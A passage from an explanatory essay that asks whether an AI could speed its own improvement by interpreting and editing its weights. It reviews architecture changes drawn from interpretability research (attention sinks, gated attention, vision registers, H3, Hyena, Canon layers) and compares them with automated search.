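Sₙ₊₁ / Sₙ > Dₙ₊₁ / Dₙ

Cycles get shorter only if each round speeds up research by a larger factor than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement. If every round makes research 10% faster and the next improvement 5% harder, the 45-day cycle from the earlier example shrinks to about 18 days after 20 rounds. If the next improvement is 15% harder each time, the cycle grows to about 109 days, even though the AI has become almost seven times faster at research. Any step that faster research can't shorten, such as a month-long test, sets a minimum length for the cycle.

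Yampolskiy's compiler fails this condition unless difficulty hardly grows at all, because its second pass adds only 3% to its speed.

Editing can raise or lower D. An edit that separates two tangled circuits, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, makes later explanations easier. A patch that overrides an old circuit without removing it gives the AI one more thing to explain. Edits can also make existing explanations and reading tools outdated. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a natural language autoencoder still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model, with noticeably worse reconstruction only for the largest model tested. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder would still work after hundreds of successive edits.

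### What researchers have measured

There is good evidence that newer models are faster at some research tasks. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports a test in which models try to speed up the code that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A person is expected to need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But every model started from the same slow code, so the results are weak evidence of how much harder each further improvement becomes. These models also did not come from an AI editing its own weights.

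Chen and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how difficulty grows, because the model doing the research stayed the same throughout. Across the ten faults, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. In a week-long attempt to fix ten faults together in a model with 72 billion weights, the agents found their best method 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it. The easy gains ran out quickly, partly because a rule against making the model refuse harmless requests disqualified several higher-scoring methods. A better researcher might also have kept finding improvements.

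Neither kind of result measures both sides of the inequality. Measuring both would require an experiment in which an AI explains its own network, edits it, and uses the edited version to find the next edit, while researchers record how long each round takes and how much faster the AI becomes. None of these experiments did that for even two rounds.

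## Architecture changes prompted by unusual activations

People can redesign a network with only a partial explanation of how it works. Designs based on the induction head started from an explained circuit, but a better-documented series of changes began when people looked inside trained networks and found activations that seemed wrong.

### Why heads attend to the first token

When an attention head finds no matching token, it still has to attend to something, usually the first token in most language models. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) named such tokens attention sinks. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, heads in every layer after the first two attended heavily to the first token.

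The first token is a convenient attention sink because every later token can attend to it. Its meaning hardly matters. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, the model still attended to them and predicted text almost as well.

An attention sink lets a head write almost nothing unless it finds a strong match elsewhere. Suppose the first token is the sink and scores 8, while twenty other tokens score 0. Softmax gives the first token 99.3% of the attention, and if its value vector is close to zero, the head writes almost nothing. If one of the other tokens scores 12 instead, that token gets 98% and the head copies its value.

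### Massive activations

For this to work, the first token needs a key that heads can detect whatever the token is. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found how models produce one. In the same Llama 2 model, at most four of about 40,000 activations at a middle layer were enormous, with the largest around 2,000, about 10,000 times the median. These activations always appeared in the same two entries of the running vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

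Before each attention step, the model rescales every running vector to a standard length. If a vector has entries of 2,000 and −1,500 and no others larger than 1 in magnitude, its length is about 2,500, and dividing by that leaves 0.8, −0.6 and values near zero. Any other token with the same two spikes ends up with almost the same vector. An attention head therefore computes nearly the same key for all of these tokens, and training can adjust the head's queries to match that key by default.

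Sun, Chen and colleagues confirmed that the spikes act as constants. Setting the four activations to zero reduced the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their average values left it almost unchanged at 68.94%.

Later work traced where the spikes come from. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early blocks of the network add them, and late blocks cancel them by adding the opposite values. In Llama 2, an early MLP's output at a spiking entry is roughly

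λ (s · h)²

where h is the MLP's input, s is a fixed direction and λ is very large. Because of the square, a token three times as closely aligned with s gets nine times the output, so a few tokens get huge values and the rest get ordinary ones.

The details are still in dispute. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models, and traces the spikes to a single entry in the MLP's input. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that removing one constant term from the queries drastically shrank the sink in the small GPT-2. Most of the design changes came before these explanations, so their designers had a much rougher understanding of the mechanism.

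### StreamingLLM

The first practical use of attention sinks left the model unchanged. As a language model writes, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, which take up more memory as the text grows. Keeping only those of the most recent tokens saves memory, but the model breaks down as soon as the first token is dropped, because the attention that went to the sink now goes to tokens that shouldn't receive it.

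Xiao and colleagues measured how serious this is in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Its perplexity was 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

They call this rule StreamingLLM. It kept several models stable over texts of 4 million tokens, with no retraining. It was up to 22.2 times faster per token than the only alternative that gave acceptable text, which recomputes the keys and values of the whole window for every new token. The model still can't use anything that has left the window, so the gain is in efficiency rather than memory. Xiao and colleagues report that several software packages for running language models have adopted StreamingLLM, including NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM.

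### Letting a head attend to nothing

Massive activations also make models harder to compress. Quantization saves memory by storing each number with fewer bits, which limits how many different values it can take. With 256 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart. If the range must run from −2,000 to 2,000, they are about 16 apart, and ordinary activations all round to the same value.

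In 2023, researchers at Qualcomm traced these outliers to softmax and proposed two ways to let a head do nothing. Evan Miller, a programmer who had read their work, thought there was a simpler one. In a blog post, *Attention Is Off By One* (Miller, 2023), he proposed adding 1 to the bottom of the softmax formula:

share of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (1 + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

When three tokens all score −50, Miller's version gives each almost no attention instead of a third. He was "99.44% sure" that this would solve the outlier problem, but he hadn't run any experiments.

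Xiao and colleagues tested the formula on models with 160 million weights, and it only partly worked. The model still relied on several early tokens, since its perplexity was 19.90 when it kept one of them and 18.01 when it kept four. A model trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text reached 18.01 when that was the only early token it kept. The ordinary model's best perplexity was 18.05, so neither change noticeably improved text prediction.

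Other experiments had similar results. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head in GPT-2 an extra learned key and value that belonged to no token. The massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as before but no better. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that adding similar keys moved the sink from the first token to those keys, and that performance was comparable.

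OpenAI used a version of Miller's idea in gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. As OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains, each head learns its own number for the bottom of the formula:

share of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(b) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Miller's formula is the case where b is 0. If b is 2 and three tokens all score 0, about 71% of the attention goes to none of them. The larger model has 64 heads in each of 36 layers, so one b per head adds only 2,304 numbers, compared with about 117 billion weights in total.

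OpenAI didn't report a comparison with and without the term, so it's unclear how much it helps. The term also hasn't removed the sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that the smaller gpt-oss model still attends heavily to the first token in its middle layers. A possible reason is that the term is a learned number with no value vector, so it can absorb attention but can't supply the constant output that a head gets from a real sink token. Absorbing spare attention may therefore be only part of what sinks do.

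### Gated attention

Alibaba's Qwen team tried a larger change and got clearer benefits. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate:

new output = output × sigmoid(W x)

Here x is the current token's rescaled running vector, W is a learned matrix, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each entry of the output has its own gate. When the gates are close to 0, the head writes almost nothing, so it no longer needs a sink.

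The team compared more than 30 variants. These results are for a model with 15 billion weights:

| Version | Attention on first token | Largest activations | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.8% |
| Best gate | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 | 60.8% |
| Same gates for every head | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 | 60.1% |
| Gates that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 | 60.1% |

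The extra weights don't explain the gain. The best gate adds about 200 million weights, and adding 400 million elsewhere in the network left the MMLU score almost unchanged. The gate slowed the model by less than 2%.

Removing the sink doesn't explain most of the improvement either. The version in the last row kept nearly all of its sink, yet it got about half of the improvement in perplexity and more than half of that on MMLU. The version with shared gates got 85% of the improvement in perplexity, though 30% of its attention still went to the first token. Qiu and colleagues credit part of the gain to something unrelated to sinks. In ordinary attention, a head multiplies by one matrix to get its values and by another to write its output, which is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix. A gate between the two lets the head compute things that a single matrix can't.

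The gate also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, a 1.7-billion-weight model failed to train without gates but trained successfully with them, scoring 56.5% on MMLU. An ungated model trained at a lower rate scored 54.4%. Qiu and colleagues suspect that smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors.

Gated models also performed better than ungated ones when the researchers extended the maximum text length from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. After the extension, the gated model scored 58.8 on a test of long texts and the ungated one scored 31.7. Before it, at 32,000 tokens, they scored 79.8 and 79.5, so the sink did little harm at lengths the model had trained on.

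This improvement came mostly from search. The Qwen team tried many gates, kept the one that scored best, and then looked inside the models to work out why it did better. But the Qualcomm researchers had already suggested gating attention because of the outliers, so inspecting activations did help make gates a candidate. Alibaba later used gated attention in a released model, Qwen3-Next.

### Registers in vision models

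A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated why DINOv2, an image model from Meta, had features that were excellent for most purposes but worked badly with LOST, a method that finds objects in images without labels.

DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots in empty parts of the background. The tokens at those spots had unusually long vectors. About 2.4% of all tokens had vectors longer than 150, while most were under 100. These outliers appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of training.

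The researchers then trained simple classifiers on single tokens to find out what information the outliers contained. From an outlier, a classifier identified the type of car in a photograph 85.2% of the time, compared with 10.8% from an ordinary patch. But a classifier correctly predicted an outlier's position in the image only 22.8% of the time, compared with 41.7% for an ordinary patch. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model was using dull patches to store information about the whole image, and losing what those patches showed.

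Their remedy was to give the model spare tokens for this purpose. They added four learned tokens, called registers, to every input and discarded them at the end. Models trained this way had no outliers among their patches. On one standard set of photographs, LOST located an object correctly this often:

| Model | Without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 11.7% | 27.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8% | 37.1% |
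| DINOv2 | 35.3% | 55.4% |

Other scores changed much less. DINOv2's accuracy at classifying images from the ImageNet collection rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. Registers therefore helped a lot with one use of the features, in two of the three models.

The explanation behind the design may be partly wrong. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced every register's activations with constants, their averages over 10,000 images. This removed any information the registers stored about individual images, but accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 86.3% to 86.2% in a model of the same size. They think registers mostly supply constants, as massive activations do in language models. But they tested only classification, so registers might still store something that matters for finding objects. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed several of the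 original claims but found that some don't hold for every model.

### Registers without retraining

A model trained without registers can get most of the benefit from a direct edit. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that a small number of neurons cause the outliers. In one version of OpenCLIP, fewer than ten neurons in one layer were consistently very active wherever an outlier was about to form. The researchers used them to move the outliers:

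1. They ran the model on a set of images and picked the neurons with the highest average activation at the outliers, 10 for OpenCLIP and 45 for DINOv2.
2. They added one blank token, a vector of zeros, to the input.
3. As the model processed an image, they copied each chosen neuron's highest activation to the blank token and set that neuron to zero everywhere else.

The outliers moved to the blank token, leaving the patches clean. Moving the activations of randomly chosen neurons had little effect. The model also depends on having the outliers somewhere, since switching the neurons off without moving their activations lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet performance by about 20%.

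The edit raised LOST's success rate on DINOv2 from 32.2% to 53.8%. A version that Meta had trained with registers reached 56.2%, so the edit achieved 90% of the gain from retraining. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 86.3%. OpenCLIP barely improved at finding objects, but trained registers hadn't helped it either.

This is better evidence for the self-improvement argument than the factual edits are. The researchers found the cause of a fault, intervened on it, and got most of the benefit that a new training run would have provided. The edit used no gradient descent, and it improved the model on a whole type of task rather than changing its answer to one question.

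But the edit only worked out so well because the fault had a simple cause. The same few neurons produce the outliers in every image, and the researchers could leave the rest of the network unexplained. Nothing suggests that weak mathematical reasoning comes from ten misplaced activations. The edit also added no new calculation to the network. It stopped the model from overwriting information about some patches, which is closer to elicitation than to a new ability. (Strictly speaking, it changes activations each time the model runs, and leaves the weights alone.)

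The researchers also knew in advance what to aim for, because Darcet and colleagues had already retrained models with registers and shown that they helped. The explanation removed the need to retrain DINOv2, but not the need for the training runs that led to the idea. Such edits might be most useful for adding a proven redesign to existing models. An AI could then upgrade itself sooner after each discovery, but it would still need training experiments to make the discoveries.

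### Growing attention scores

The largest attention score, which developers monitor during training, prompted two further changes. If scores keep growing, softmax gives nearly all the attention weight to one token. With scores of 100 and 90, the shares are 99.995% and 0.005%. The gradient then carries very little information about whether the head should attend elsewhere, and training can become unstable.

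Google researchers reported in 2023 that they ran into this problem when scaling a vision transformer to 22 billion weights. They used query-key normalization, which rescales each query and key to a standard length before multiplying them. Apart from a learned scaling factor, the attention score then depends only on the angle between the two vectors, so it can't grow just because the vectors get longer.

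The Chinese company Moonshot AI had the same problem with Kimi K2, a language model it released in 2025. Kimi K2 uses a memory-saving form of attention that doesn't compute full keys when the model runs, which makes normalizing them awkward. Moonshot AI therefore shrank the weights instead. After each training step, if a head's largest score S was above 100, the procedure multiplied that head's query and key weights by

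√(100 / S)

If S is 400, both sets of weights are halved, which brings the score down to 100. Moonshot AI reported that it trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens with no sudden jumps in the loss.

This clipping directly edits the weights each time a score gets too high. It requires only a threshold and a formula, so no one has to know what the head does, or even why its scores are growing.

### How much explanation each change needed

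The changes range from a response to one monitored number to an edit based on a tested mechanism:

| Change | What prompted it | Main gain | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | Attention maps, with a partial explanation | Efficiency | Software for running language models |
| Extra softmax term | Outliers traced to softmax | Easier compression was the aim; no clear gain in ability | gpt-oss, MiMo-V2-Flash |
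| Gated attention | Search, with an explanation afterwards | Ability and stability | Qwen3-Next |
| Trained registers | Odd attention maps, with a disputed explanation | Ability to locate objects | DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2 |
| Registers without retraining | A mechanism tested by intervention | Ability to locate objects | Research models |
| Query-key normalization | A monitored number | Stability | Qwen3, Gemma 3 |
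| Clipping | A monitored number | Stability | Kimi K2 |

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes the softmax term in Xiaomi's language model MiMo-V2-Flash as the same kind that gpt-oss uses. All the models named in the last column have published weights, so anyone can check how they work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architectures of their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell which of these changes the leading closed models of 2026 use.

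## Architecture changes prompted by a known circuit

An explained circuit should be a better guide to design than an odd activation, because it shows which operations a network relies on and in what order. The induction head is the best test of this. The papers introducing two language-model architectures, H3 and Hyena, credit research on it, and one small part of H3 has remained in use longer than the rest.

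### Two early cases in vision

Some redesigns came from looking inside a network before anyone had traced a full circuit. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced a tool that shows which image patterns activate each part of a network. Zeiler and Fergus used it on AlexNet, which had won the best-known image-recognition contest the year before. AlexNet's first layer slides filters, small grids of weights, across the image. These filters mostly picked up very fine or very coarse detail, with little in between, and the next layer contained artefacts because the filters moved four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the filters from 11 pixels wide to 7 and moved them two pixels at a time. The correct label was then missing from the network's top five guesses for 16.5% of images, down from 18.1%. They chose these changes using the visualizations,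 though anyone tuning the network might have tried the same settings.

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, explained why image generators often produced a faint grid. When a generator enlarges an image, each pixel contributes to a small patch of the larger one. If the patches are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, then in one dimension the new pixels alternately receive one and two contributions. In two dimensions they receive one, two or four, which produces a checkerboard. Enlarging the image by ordinary resizing and then applying a filter fixes this, because every pixel then receives the same number of contributions. The explanation is excellent, but it comes from the arithmetic of one operation and did not require working out what the trained weights do.

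### What H3 added

A state-space model reads text by updating a fixed-size summary at every token. The computation it needs grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, much more slowly than a transformer's. In 2022 these models were clearly worse than transformers at predicting language, and Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*.

They used two artificial tests, variants of which Olsson and colleagues had linked to in-context learning. In the marker test, a model has to recall the token that followed a special marker. In the pairs test, usually called associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", then sees "a" again and has to answer "2". They trained models with two layers:

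| Model | Marker test | Pairs test |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D, a state-space model | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces, another | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models lacked two operations: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens in different places. They designed H3 to do both. For a single channel, its output is

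output = Q × memory(shift(K) × V)

The model computes Q, K and V from each token, much like attention's queries, keys and values. In its simplest form, the shift moves every key one place along, so that each position holds the key of the token before it. The memory carries earlier results forward, and the two multiplications act as gates. This is how a channel that looks for "a" would handle the text "a 3 b 5 a":

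| Position | Token | Shifted key (was the last token "a"?) | Value | Memory | Query (is this token "a"?) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | b | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | a | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The design closely resembles an induction head. The shift performs the function of the previous-token head, and it applies only to the keys, where the circuit needs the previous token.

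The new layer also helped on real text. Among models with about 125 million weights, Gated State Spaces had a perplexity of 24.0 (lower is better), H3 had 21.0 and a transformer had 20.6, so H3 closed nearly nine-tenths of the gap between Gated State Spaces and the transformer. Fu and colleagues also built hybrids that kept two ordinary attention layers. The H3 hybrid reached 19.6 and the Gated State Spaces hybrid 19.8, both better than the transformer. But H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces fell from 3 points to 0.2 in the hybrids, presumably because attention already supplies the missing operations.

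The largest H3 hybrid had 2.7 billion weights and a perplexity of 5.4, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a public transformer of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion weights generated text up to 2.4 times faster than a transformer.

The tests are only partly due to the discovery of the circuit. Associative recall has roots in memory models from 1969, long before the transformer. Olsson and colleagues gave researchers a reason to think that a language model's performance on associative recall matters.

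### Hyena, and a test that was too easy

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues took the same approach further in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023). They described their tests as grounded in mechanistic interpretability, and made them harder with longer texts and larger vocabularies. Their design, Hyena, alternates between a long convolution and a gate. The convolution takes a weighted sum of all earlier tokens, weighting each one only by how far back it is. The gate then multiplies the result by a number computed from the current token. H3 is the special case with two rounds of these steps.

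Hyena scored 97.2% on associative recall over 131,000 tokens, while H3 scored 0.6%. A Hyena model with 355 million weights roughly matched a transformer of the same size on ordinary text (a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1) with about 20% less training computation. The artificial tests also ranked architectures in the same order as real text. That matching order would be very useful to an AI redesigning itself, because it could compare designs by training two-layer models on toy tasks, which takes very little computation.

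The ranking was less reliable than it looked. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 language models and found that H3, Hyena and similar designs still trailed attention. On average, 82% of the gap came from associative recall, the very skill that H3 and Hyena had apparently mastered. It mattered on only 6.4% of tokens, such as the second "Rice" in a text that has already mentioned Tim Rice. On those tokens, a transformer with 70 million weights beat a Hyena model with 1.4 billion. (Poli and colleagues had compared Hyena with a GPT-style transformer, while Arora and colleagues used a stronger, more modern one, which may explain some of the disagreement.)

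The old test had a small vocabulary and only one question, always at the end of the text. Real text requires many recalls at different distances. This is hard for a convolution because its weights are the same for every text. If the earlier "Tim" is 10 tokens back in one article and 300 back in another, the model needs some part that handles each distance. When the researchers tested two-layer models on many recalls per text, attention models with 64-entry vectors succeeded at every length up to 512 tokens. The convolutional models scored above 90% only when their vectors had at least as many entries as the text had tokens.

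Arora and colleagues then tested the diagnosis by adding attention to three layers of a plain convolutional model with roughly 360 million weights, but only for tokens that had already appeared in the text. Perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the 9.44 of a transformer of about the same size. Adding attention for randomly chosen tokens instead raised perplexity to 12.94. With unrestricted attention in those three layers, the model reached 8.59, which beat the transformer with 18% less computation.

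This explanation is convincing because it predicted which tokens needed attention. It is less impressive as a source of new designs, because the repair put back some of the attention that Hyena had removed.

### Whether the gains lasted

H3 worried some people in AI safety because it seemed to show interpretability speeding up capabilities. Lawrence Chan has said this worry was partly why he and Marius Hobbhahn wrote a post on whether to publish such research. In a reply to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 forum post about H3, he doubted that the example meant much. Researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but as far as he knew, none had contributed to the best models or persisted with scaling. He thought the same was true of almost all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks. Someone asked which ones had lasted besides attention,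 and the answer was residual connections, better position encodings and layer normalization, none of which came from reverse-engineering a trained network.

Chan also pointed out that very few advances last, so each failure is weak evidence about the next case, and a single success could matter a great deal.

Three years later, his judgement needs a small correction. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) traces the short convolutions in newer designs back to H3's shift. These convolutions blend each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. Mamba2, a later state-space model, and Gated DeltaNet, a related design, both use them. Large hybrid models now combine these designs with attention. Falcon-H1, with more than 30 billion weights, uses Mamba2, and Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion, uses Gated DeltaNet. When Allen-Zhu removed the convolution from Mamba2, its performance dropped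 to the level of gated linear attention, the weakest design in the comparison.

So a piece of a circuit-inspired design is still in use at about 30 times the scale of the largest H3 model. How much it contributes there is unknown, since none of these comparisons includes a large hybrid trained without it. The hybrids also owe much of their ability to their attention layers. Attention-free models still have the weakness that Arora and colleagues described in 2023. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) tested such models, with up to 8 billion weights, on recalling a birth year from a short text. When 500 unrelated tokens intervened, they were right 72% to 98% of the time, while transformers were right at least 99.5% of the time.

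### The same convolution, found by search

The credit also depends on whether anyone would have found the convolution without the circuit. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) reported finding it with an evolutionary search that rewrote the transformer, a few months before Elhage and colleagues described induction heads.

The search worked on short programs built from basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. It started from copies of the transformer, changed them at random, trained each version briefly and kept those that predicted text best. It tried about 25,000 versions at a reported average of 1.1 hours each, or roughly 27,500 hours on one of Google's AI chips.

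Two changes in the winning program reliably helped. One squared the output of the MLP's neurons. The other added a short convolution after the query, key and value computations in each attention head, so that each query, key and value combines information from the current token and the two before it. With this convolution, an induction head could fit into one layer instead of two.

With 500 million weights, the new design matched a standard transformer using 4.2 times less training computation. With 1.9 billion, it needed about a third of the standard transformer's computation. These savings come from all the changes combined, of which squaring the neurons' outputs was the most effective.

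The search therefore arrived at nearly the same operation as the circuit analysis, but without any explanation. The difference is that the circuit suggests only the keys need the previous token, while the search put convolutions on queries and values too. The search also returned some useless changes, including a step that multiplied activations by −1.12 to no effect, and the researchers had to run further experiments to find out which changes mattered.

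Yet Mamba's convolution came through H3, whose designers could explain what the operation was for, and not from Primer, whose search had found it first. Allen-Zhu, who works on this component, learned of Primer only after releasing the first version of his own paper. People didn't need an explanation to find the operation, but having one may have helped them notice it and know where to use it. An AI with enough computing power to rerun such a search would benefit less from an explanation than people do.

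### Canon layers

Allen-Zhu starts from the same two-step recall as the induction head, though he doesn't present his design as a product of interpretability. Using a whole layer of attention to pass a token to its neighbour is, he thinks, like shooting a bird with a cannon. His alternative, the Canon layer, adds the neighbouring tokens directly:

new hₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

Here h is a vector at position t, and each w is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of h. Earlier designs used such convolutions inside attention or its replacement. Allen-Zhu also puts them before attention, before the MLP and inside the MLP.

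On a simple task of copying 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed vectors of at least 128 entries. With a Canon layer or a second attention layer, 16 entries were enough, as we would expect from the circuit.

Other results show that the recall circuit is at best a partial explanation of why Canon layers work. In one test, a model reads a shuffled list of links and has to name the item several links along from a starting point. An ordinary 12-layer transformer was nearly always wrong at four links, while the same model with Canon layers was right more than half the time at eight. The layers still helped when each link was 10 to 14 tokens long, far more than the four tokens a Canon layer mixes. Even with fixed random weights, they clearly improved performance. So the layers do something more general than copy the previous token.

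Gains on toy tasks often vanish in real models, and for a while these seemed to. At 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, a common size for academic experiments, the benefit was mostly smaller than the difference between two runs of the same model. Allen-Zhu then trained 64 larger models. With 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens, Canon layers raised MMLU from 60.6% to 62.4%, and the model reached the ordinary transformer's final score with about 28% fewer tokens. The layers add less than 0.2% to the number of weights and, in an optimised version, 2 to 3% to the time per training step. (The Canon models also used a reduced form of position encoding, so the gain belongs to the two changes together.)

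These experiments also suggest that later, more elaborate designs owed much of their success to the same simple operation. Gated DeltaNet has a rule for correcting what its memory already holds, which gated linear attention lacks. Allen-Zhu found that when both had Canon layers, their training curves were almost identical, although Gated DeltaNet still scored one point higher on MMLU at 8 billion weights.

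Short convolutions have since appeared in two much larger open models, Inkling (975 billion weights) and Marin (535 billion). Marin's attention applies them only to the keys, as the circuit suggests. Allen-Zhu, who proposed Canon layers, ran all these tests himself, but he has published the code and results.

For self-improvement, the small tests may matter more than the layers. Tests on models with fewer than 100 million weights predicted the result at 8 billion, and each run cost 100 to 1,000 times less. An AI that understood which skills to test could discard bad designs long before a full training run. But a test can mislead if it leaves out the difficult part of the skill, as happened with Hyena.

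### Number embeddings and lookup tables

Two newer designs began from other findings. Researchers had found that language models represent numbers partly as positions on circles of different sizes, the Fourier features mentioned earlier. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) builds this into the model's input by giving each number a single token whose vector contains a sine and a cosine for every digit. For 42, the ones digit is two-tenths of the way round one circle, at 72 degrees, and the whole number is 42 hundredths of the way round a second, at about 151 degrees. Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles. For 7 + 5, the angles on the first circle are 252 and 180 degrees, which add up to one full turn plus 72 degrees, the position for 2, which is the correct last digit.

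On six-digit decimal addition, models with these embeddings reached 99% accuracy with 1/64 as much training data as models with ordinary tokens. A finding about trained networks led directly to a better design, but the models were small and the task was only arithmetic. The technique was also familiar, because transformers have used sines and cosines to encode positions since 2017, and the new information was that models already learn this form for numbers.

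Engram, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), relies much less on interpretability. It adds a large table to a transformer. The model uses the last two or three tokens to find an entry, and a gate controls how much of that entry to add to the running vector. This resembles the table of facts that an AI might substitute for its MLPs, except that training fills the table from the start. An Engram model with 27 billion weights scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, than a model of the same size and compute without the table.

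DeepSeek's researchers motivate the design partly with an interpretability finding that a model uses several early layers just to assemble a name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" from its tokens. After training, they also used interpretability tools to argue that the table reduces the need for early layers to do this work. But the central idea comes from n-gram models, which predicted text from the last few words long before neural networks did. The researchers chose the table's size by training models with different splits between the table and the rest of the model, then comparing the losses. Interpretability gave them a reason to expect a gain and an explanation for it, but the design would make sense without either.

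### The cases compared

Here "search" means an automated search over designs, not ordinary tuning by people.

| Insight | Change | Measured gain | Largest scale tested | Did search find it too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's filters missed medium detail | Smaller filters, smaller steps | Top-five error fell from 18.1% to 16.5% | ImageNet classifiers | No known case |
| Overlapping patches cause checkerboards | Resize first, then filter | Cleaner images | Image generators | No known case |
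| Recall needs the previous token and a comparison | H3's shift and gates | Perplexity fell from 24.0 to 21.0 without attention | 2.7 billion weights as a hybrid; short convolutions continue in an 80-billion-weight hybrid | Yes, Primer found a similar convolution |
| Recall tests expose weak designs | Hyena's long convolutions and gates | About 20% less training computation for similar perplexity | 1.4 billion weights, where it lost to attention on recall | No known case |
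| Recall distances vary between texts | Attention in three layers | Perplexity fell from 11.01 to 8.59 | About 360 million weights | No known case, but hybrids already existed |
| Attention wastes a layer on passing information to neighbours | Canon layers | About 28% fewer training tokens | 8 billion weights; similar convolutions at 975 billion | Partly, in Primer |
| Models represent numbers as positions on circles | Fourier number embeddings | 64 times less data for six-digit addition | Small arithmetic models | No known case |
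| Early layers spend effort assembling familiar phrases | Engram's lookup table | 3.4 points on MMLU | 27 billion weights | No, but the idea is older and trial runs set the table's size |

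## Understanding compared with search

Search needs only a supply of variants and a way to score them, whereas designing from an explanation requires the explanation to be right about the part being changed. If trials take little compute and the score is good, an AI could keep improving without learning why its changes work, and using compute to interpret its weights would leave less for trials. Search also directly tests what it is meant to improve, while an accurate explanation can still lead to the wrong change. For example, Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit, and the classifiers in AxBench recognised concepts almost perfectly but were poor at steering.

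### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known case for search. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes a pattern that recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes it. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The pattern was repeated in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it eventually wins. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can do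 this without limit.

Sutton was criticizing the use of human knowledge about a subject such as chess, which differs from knowledge of what a trained network does. An AI that used vast computation to explain its own weights would also be relying on computation, and what it recovered would have originally come from learning. So the bitter lesson doesn't rule out the self-improvement argument. But Sutton also holds that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that designers should build in only the methods for discovering them. If he is right, the AI's explanation of itself would be enormous, and there would be little to gain from rewriting it by hand.

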